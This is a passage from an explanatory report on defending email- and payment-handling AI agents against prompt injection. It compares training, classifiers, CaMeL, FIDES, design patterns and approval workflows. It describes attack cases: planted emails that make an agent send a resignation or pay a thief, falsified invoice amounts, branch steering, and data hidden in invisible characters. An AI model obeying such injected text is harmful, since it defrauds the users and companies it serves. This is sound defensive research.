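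The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater general ability made it easier to attack with ordinary sentences. If so, the training helped more than the table shows. They report no noticeable loss of general ability and cite the finished model's high position on a public leaderboard, but that doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the training.

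Combining defences helped more. Adding the warning, which is only a few lines of text, cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning was 10.8%, so the warning accounted for most of the protection in this scenario.

OpenAI takes a similar approach with the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, then uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked and releases the improved version.

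This attacker can try to cause harm that takes tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas Google's tests required one extra tool call. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update.

Newer research trains the attacker and the defender together. In *CoDeL* (2026), the attacker searches for injections that beat the current defender, the defender trains on them, and the process repeats. *CoER* (2026) also has the two sides evolve together. CoDeL's training data includes conversations with no injection, which is a sensible precaution after SecAlign because a defender trained only on attacks can do well in training by ignoring everything.

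### Classifiers and false alarms

A company can also put a classifier between the agent and its mail. This is a separate program, often another language model, that examines incoming text or the agent's proposed action and flags suspected injections. It works with any model, and it adds little delay because it can run while the agent prepares its answer. David C warns against classifiers that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

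A classifier that catches attacks may also flag many harmless emails. Shi and colleagues ran one on 1,000 spam emails that contained no injections, pairing each email with ten different user requests. It raised false alarms in 31.1% of cases when the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and in 82.1% when it used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The classifier was built to detect unsafe content in general, and spam resembles some of what it was trained to flag. In a separate experiment with genuine emails and a different agent model, a classifier of this kind raised no false alarms, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own mail.

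Asking the agent's own model to check for an injection worked better on the spam, with false alarms in 2% of cases for Pro and none for Flash. It detected at least 98.7% of the attacks in a static test with Pro, and between 65% and 88% with Flash, depending on the attacking program.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem in a busy mailbox. Suppose again that the accounts-payable agent receives 5,000 outside messages a month and that one in 1,000 contains an injection. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 harmless messages, so even if it caught all five injections, ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. A 31.1% rate would produce about 1,550 false alarms a month. If the company blocks flagged messages automatically, some suppliers won't get paid on time. If it sends them to a clerk, the clerk has to read a large part of the mail the agent was supposed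 to handle.

The company could raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more attacks. Shi and colleagues saw this trade-off in a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a model's attention, which determines how much each token affects the others. The detector caught 87% of one program's attacks and 69% of another's at a setting that raised false alarms on 10% of harmless emails.

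Another kind of classifier is given only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, not the untrusted text, and checks whether the action makes sense. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, something is probably wrong. This was the strongest defence in the Gemini 2.0 tests, where no more than 3% of attacks succeeded against it, even when the attacking programs could adapt.

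The check would be less useful in the accounts office, where a payment to a thief's account looks like a normal part of "deal with the new invoices". A similar check stopped few of the forged-data attacks that Choi and colleagues tested. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss an attack whose goal resembles the user's. It may also flag legitimate actions that the user didn't mention, but they did not measure how often this happens.

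### Whether the flaw can be removed

David C doubts that anyone can fully mitigate prompt injection while models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Marking and training only make the model less likely to obey an injected instruction. Nobody can test every text an attacker might write, so a low attack success rate in tests does not rule out wording that works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 recent defences against injections and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these developers almost certainly know about the problem. According to Shi and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, the academic consensus is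 that training alone cannot fully solve it.

Developers mostly claim only that they can keep making attacks rarer and more expensive. OpenAI compares injection to scams aimed at people and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Successive models have become more resistant on the same tests. Companies also accept some fraud already, since human clerks sometimes pay fake invoices, so an agent that made fewer such mistakes could still be an improvement. Nasr and colleagues don't refute this argument, because they gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much breaking it would cost a thief.

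The developers' argument is weak because undefended models are so cheap to attack. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. Even if better defences raised that cost a hundredfold, it would still be under $1,000, which is less than the amount of many invoices. The comparison with clerks also fails when many companies' agents run on the same model, because an attacker can reuse an injection against all of them, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool another.

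It's also unclear how general the improvement is. Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0.2% for GPT-5 and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on AgentDojo. On SEP, a test that puts extra instructions into ordinary text tasks, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. Developers may have concentrated on agents because attacks on them can do more harm. But if these models had learned a general rule against following instructions in data, they would probably do much better on SEP.

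Wallace and colleagues suggest changing how models represent their input by using special embeddings for messages of different ranks. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Software could add a signal to the embedding of every token in an email to mark its source, and the sender could not remove the signal by rewording the email. This would directly address David C's objection, because instructions and data would no longer reach the model in the same form.

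More speculatively, Shi and colleagues think a language model may contain something like the part of a processor that keeps track of which instruction to carry out next. If researchers could find this mechanism, software might be able to detect when the model starts taking its instructions from an email.

Neither proposal would necessarily enforce the distinction. A signal in the embedding can mark who wrote the text, but training still determines how the model uses that signal. If Ye and colleagues are right that models obey injections mainly because they misidentify the source, a reliable signal could prevent many attacks. It would help less with a model that correctly identifies the supplier's text but follows its instructions anyway. Wallace and colleagues left special embeddings for future work, and the internal instruction tracker remains a hypothesis. A convincing test would have to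 show that a capable agent built this way resists adaptive attacks and still does its job.

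## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

An attacker who keeps trying may find wording that even a well-trained and filtered model obeys. A company can prepare for this by restricting what the software around the model will carry out, so that a fooled model still can't send money to a thief.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces privilege separation to operating systems, where one trusted process has full access and the others have to go through a narrow interface. In an agent built this way, one model chooses the actions and another reads the untrusted text.

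### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" idea, in which a privileged model has tools but sees only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that the researchers found in his idea. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

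CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Suppose the clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to pay today's invoice from a supplier called Harper.

1. The privileged model writes a short program from the clerk's request, before anything has read the email. CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python, which models write well.

```
email  = get_latest_email(sender="Harper")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email, output=Number)
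vendor = look_up_vendor("Harper")
schedule_payment(account=vendor.account, amount=amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a number. The interpreter labels the number untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. The vendor lookup returns an account number, which the interpreter labels as coming from the vendor database.
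5. Before scheduling the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. The policy might accept an account only from the vendor database, and an untrusted amount only below a limit. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the clerk.

If the email contains an instruction for the agent to send out every supplier's bank details, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a number.

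### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL prevents untrusted content from adding tool calls to the program and checks the data in each call against the company's policy. These protections are not guaranteed to stop every harmful result of an injection.

A false value can still satisfy the policy. If the policy accepts any amount under $5,000, a hostile invoice can make the quarantined model return $4,999. Untrusted data can also determine which part of a program runs. A program might pay small invoices immediately and send large ones to the clerk, so an attacker can avoid the clerk by falsifying the amount. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems, calls this "branch steering" and permits it.

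CaMeL also trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025) object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker may trick an employee into pasting hostile text into that request. They add that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary can repeat an attacker's instruction to a user who then follows it. Tallam and Miller work for a security company, SentinelAI, but both gaps follow from CaMeL's design.

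CaMeL's software may also fall short of its design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that its tracking can miss some of the ways secret or untrusted data affects later actions. They also point out that there is no mathematical proof that the tracking is complete.

The CaMeL paper itself says that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Someone has to write and update the policies, and users can tire of approving exceptions.

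### What the checks cost

The CaMeL paper claims to have "effectively" solved AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's task completion on that suite at 67%. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks on and off. They planned 432 runs under attack for each row of the table, but many did not finish.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in finished runs |
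|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models alone stopped almost every attack. The policy checks stopped the rest, but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent could finish.

AgentDojo's attacks make CaMeL's policy checks look less useful than they are, which might lead a company to leave them off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. Choi and colleagues tested attacks that forge data instead, which require no extra call. A quarter of these attacks beat CaMeL without policy checks, and none beat its strictest setting.

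CaMeL also needs more computation. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), it used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer screen. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails with the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds, a delay that would annoy a customer waiting for a chatbot but hardly matter for an invoice due next week.

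### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program first.

Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a vendor record, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either source is.

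FIDES then applies two main rules. A consequential tool call, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the data that led to it is trusted. The agent can send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

With these rules alone, an agent that read one outside email could no longer pay anyone. FIDES therefore stores untrusted values in variables, so the model can pass a name such as "invoice_amount" to a tool without processing the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, a quarantined model can process them and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The answer may be wrong, but a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

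Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic agent in the table is an ordinary agent loop, and the average gives each environment equal weight.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
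| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The injection counts leave out cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that the policies allowed. The headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both have the checks on. An unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks on average, while FIDES completes 50%. GPT-4o is an old model, and OpenAI's o1 used the variables better, so a current model would probably lose fewer tasks.

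FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent in the screen-operation test. Costa and colleagues did not design it for operating screens, so the figure may be a poor guide to its token use on email tasks. FIDES's formal guarantee covers only the direct movement of data, so an outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent uses.

### When the user tells the agent to obey a document

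Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to block, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Garby and colleagues built RANDORI, an agent that handles more of these tasks. The model first tries out its program on artificial data. Before it sees any real outside data, it can also mark specific untrusted values as acceptable for a specific use, a step called endorsement. A computer-checked proof covers how the interpreter tracks data.

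With GPT-5.2 and the checks always on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing endorsement blocked this attack but lowered task completion with Qwen3.7-plus from 75% to 62.5%. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks.

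The CaMeL paper reports a successful attack of the same kind and places it outside what its system tries to prevent. An accounts office can't exclude such attacks so easily, because every invoice specifies whom to pay and how much. Labels can show that an invoice came from outside, but not whether the company owes the money. To check that, the company needs a separate record, such as the purchase order its staff created when they ordered the goods.

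### Six narrower designs

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six design patterns to prevent untrusted input from triggering a consequential action once an agent has read it.

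| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
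| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | Falsify a value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

In one example of map-reduce, an agent finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to label it an invoice, but it can't make the agent open or send other files.

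*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that planning-first designs give up interactivity, so an agent that fixes its plan early may be unable to respond to something it discovers halfway through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and discuss what each design loses, but they don't measure task completion or attack success. Their argument that narrow agents lose less is convincing for repetitive work such as invoices, though a company would have to test it.

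### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler planning rule. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule is broader than Willison's lethal trifecta because the third property includes changes such as payments as well as ways to send data out.

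The original accounts-payable agent has all three properties and acts without approval, so it breaks the rule. The company could accept mail only from trusted senders, but the agent would still be exposed if a thief took over a supplier's mailbox. It could keep the agent away from real records, but then the agent would be useless for paying invoices. It could also require approval for payments and outgoing email.

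Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, describes a diagram that labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too generous, because an agent that reads outside mail and can write to customers, but has no private data, could still send them a false notice that the company's bank account has changed. Counting properties by session also misses the planted-note attack, which spans two sessions.

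Meta's text qualifies the rule more than the diagram does. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of injection and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms an action without reading it.

### OWASP's advice on goal hijacking

OWASP recommends several measures against Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), and some have much better evidence than others. The table is ordered roughly from strongest to weakest evidence.

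| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treat outside text as untrusted and keep it away from the model that chooses actions | Strong. With policy checks on, no attack that broke the policies succeeded in the AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and FIDES | Values can still be false, and the agent completes fewer tasks |
| Least privilege | Strong. Software refuses a forbidden call however badly the model is fooled | An attacker can misuse the permissions that remain |
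| Checks on whether an action fits the user's intent | Mixed. A check held attacks on a Gemini email assistant to 3%, but a similar one stopped few forged-data attacks | Many attacks resemble the user's task |
| Sanitising data | Mixed. Removing punctuation stopped nearly all forged records in one test, but made harmless records harder to read | Attackers and honest senders use the same characters |
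| Human approval of high-impact actions | Plausible, but with little direct measurement | Approvers can be tired or misinformed |
| Red-team tests | Good at finding weaknesses | They block nothing, and cover only the attacks that testers try |
| Monitoring | Indirect. An alarm can cut an attack short | The first payment may already have gone |
| Locked system prompts | Weak against injection | The attacker doesn't need to edit the prompt |
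| Signed "intent capsules" | No published attack test that would support them | A signature can't show what the model is trying to do |

Vendors' versions of the advice start with handling outside text. The first ASI01 control in LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* concerns natural-language inputs, and Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* begins with structurally separating untrusted content. Starting there makes sense if the company separates the content in software. Hines and colleagues found that telling the model to treat email as untrusted is a much weaker defense.

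Least privilege should limit individual actions as well as access to systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder is authorised to take. The accounts-payable agent may be authorised to log in to the payment system but not to pay a new account. Aikido, another security vendor, describes a related OWASP principle called "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task needs.

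Locking the system prompt prevents someone from quietly changing the agent's standing instructions, and keeps a record of authorised changes. But an injection gets the model to do something else without changing those instructions. An intent capsule, a signed record of the agent's goal and limits that accompanies each run, has the same problem if software checks only the signature. It could help more if software compared each tool call with those limits. Most of the protection would then come from the limits, as in CaMeL.

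### What a human approver can catch

A clerk who approves payments can stop an attack only if the screen shows what is wrong. If a hijacked agent writes the explanation, it may repeat the attacker's false claims, as the coding assistants did when Choi and colleagues gave them forged data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an outgoing email can hide stolen data in invisible characters, so even a careful reader might approve it.

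The approval screen should take its facts from the original systems. It should show the account from the payment request next to the account on file and the date the account on file was last changed. The clerk can then see a mismatch even if the agent has described the payment as routine.

Fatigue is the other danger when people must approve an agent's actions. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research in which people found repeated app notices annoying and stopped reading them, and other work suggesting that laypeople often rely too much on a computer's advice while experts ignore good advice. None of these studies measured how many fraudulent payments a clerk catches when an agent proposes them. A direct experiment would mix a few such payments into a normal day's approvals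 and vary the number of approvals.

Tallam and Miller suggest three tiers of permission. The agent could read low-risk data freely, but would need quick confirmation for some changes inside the user's own environment and stronger approval for actions such as bank transfers. They support the idea with results from other access-control systems, not with a test on agents.

In an accounts office, nearly every useful action is a bank transfer, so the company needs finer tiers. If it makes 1,000 payments a month, approving all of them means nearly 50 decisions each working day. If rules select only the riskiest 5% for approval, the clerk has two or three a day and time to phone a supplier. But the rules may miss a fraudulent payment, which would then go out without human review.

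### The accounts-payable agent, redesigned

The company can apply these ideas by dividing the agent's work between two models and ordinary software.

1. Software collects the mail and matches each sender to a vendor on file. It sends mail from unknown senders to a clerk.
2. A reading model with no tools examines one email at a time. It returns an invoice number, a purchase order number, an amount, a due date and a category from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "change of details".
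3. Software compares those fields with the purchase order and the vendor record.
4. A second model turns the clerk's request into actions from a fixed list. It never sees text that a supplier wrote.
5. The payment tool accepts a vendor number and an invoice number, but no account number. Software inserts the account from the vendor database, so neither model sees any bank details.
6. The reply tool fills in a standard message and sends it only to the address on file.

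Some fields can come from the invoice, but the important ones can't.

| Field | Where it comes from | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Vendor database | Only a person can change it, after phoning the supplier on a known number |
| Amount | Invoice | Must match the purchase order within 2% |
| Due date | Invoice | Must fall within the contract's payment terms |
| Reply address | Vendor database | The agent can't write to anyone else |
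| Manager's approval | Finance system | An email never counts as approval |

Staff should also verify the vendor-database fields that suppliers fill in before the payment software can use them.

A clerk approves the first payment to any vendor, the first payment after a change of account, any payment above a set limit, and any invoice that has no matching purchase order or looks like a duplicate. The software also stops for the day if total payments pass a cap, which limits the damage from a mistake in the other rules.

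This design blocks most of the earlier attacks. If an attacker emails a request for other suppliers' bank details, the model that reads it has neither the details nor a way to send them. A false account number does not affect the payment, whether it arrives in today's email or in an old note. A forged email from the finance director fails because the software looks for approvals only in the finance system.

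Some attacks remain possible. A dishonest supplier with a genuine $10,000 order could inflate the invoice by up to $200 without anyone checking. A hostile email could make the reading model miscategorize the invoice that came with it, which would delay payment. A thief who controls a supplier's mailbox can still ask for a change of account, and the company then depends on the employee who makes the phone call. An insider who can create purchase orders could commit fraud without fooling a model.

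The new agent also does less useful work. The original could answer an unusual question, settle a dispute by reading several old emails, or pay a one-off supplier the same afternoon. The new one passes these jobs to a clerk. It can still accept a later due date from a supplier, but only if the contract allows it.

How much this matters depends on how many invoices end up with a clerk. The company could count them before switching by running last month's mail through the new design. If most purchases have no purchase order, the agent would do little more than copy figures from emails into a queue for staff to check.
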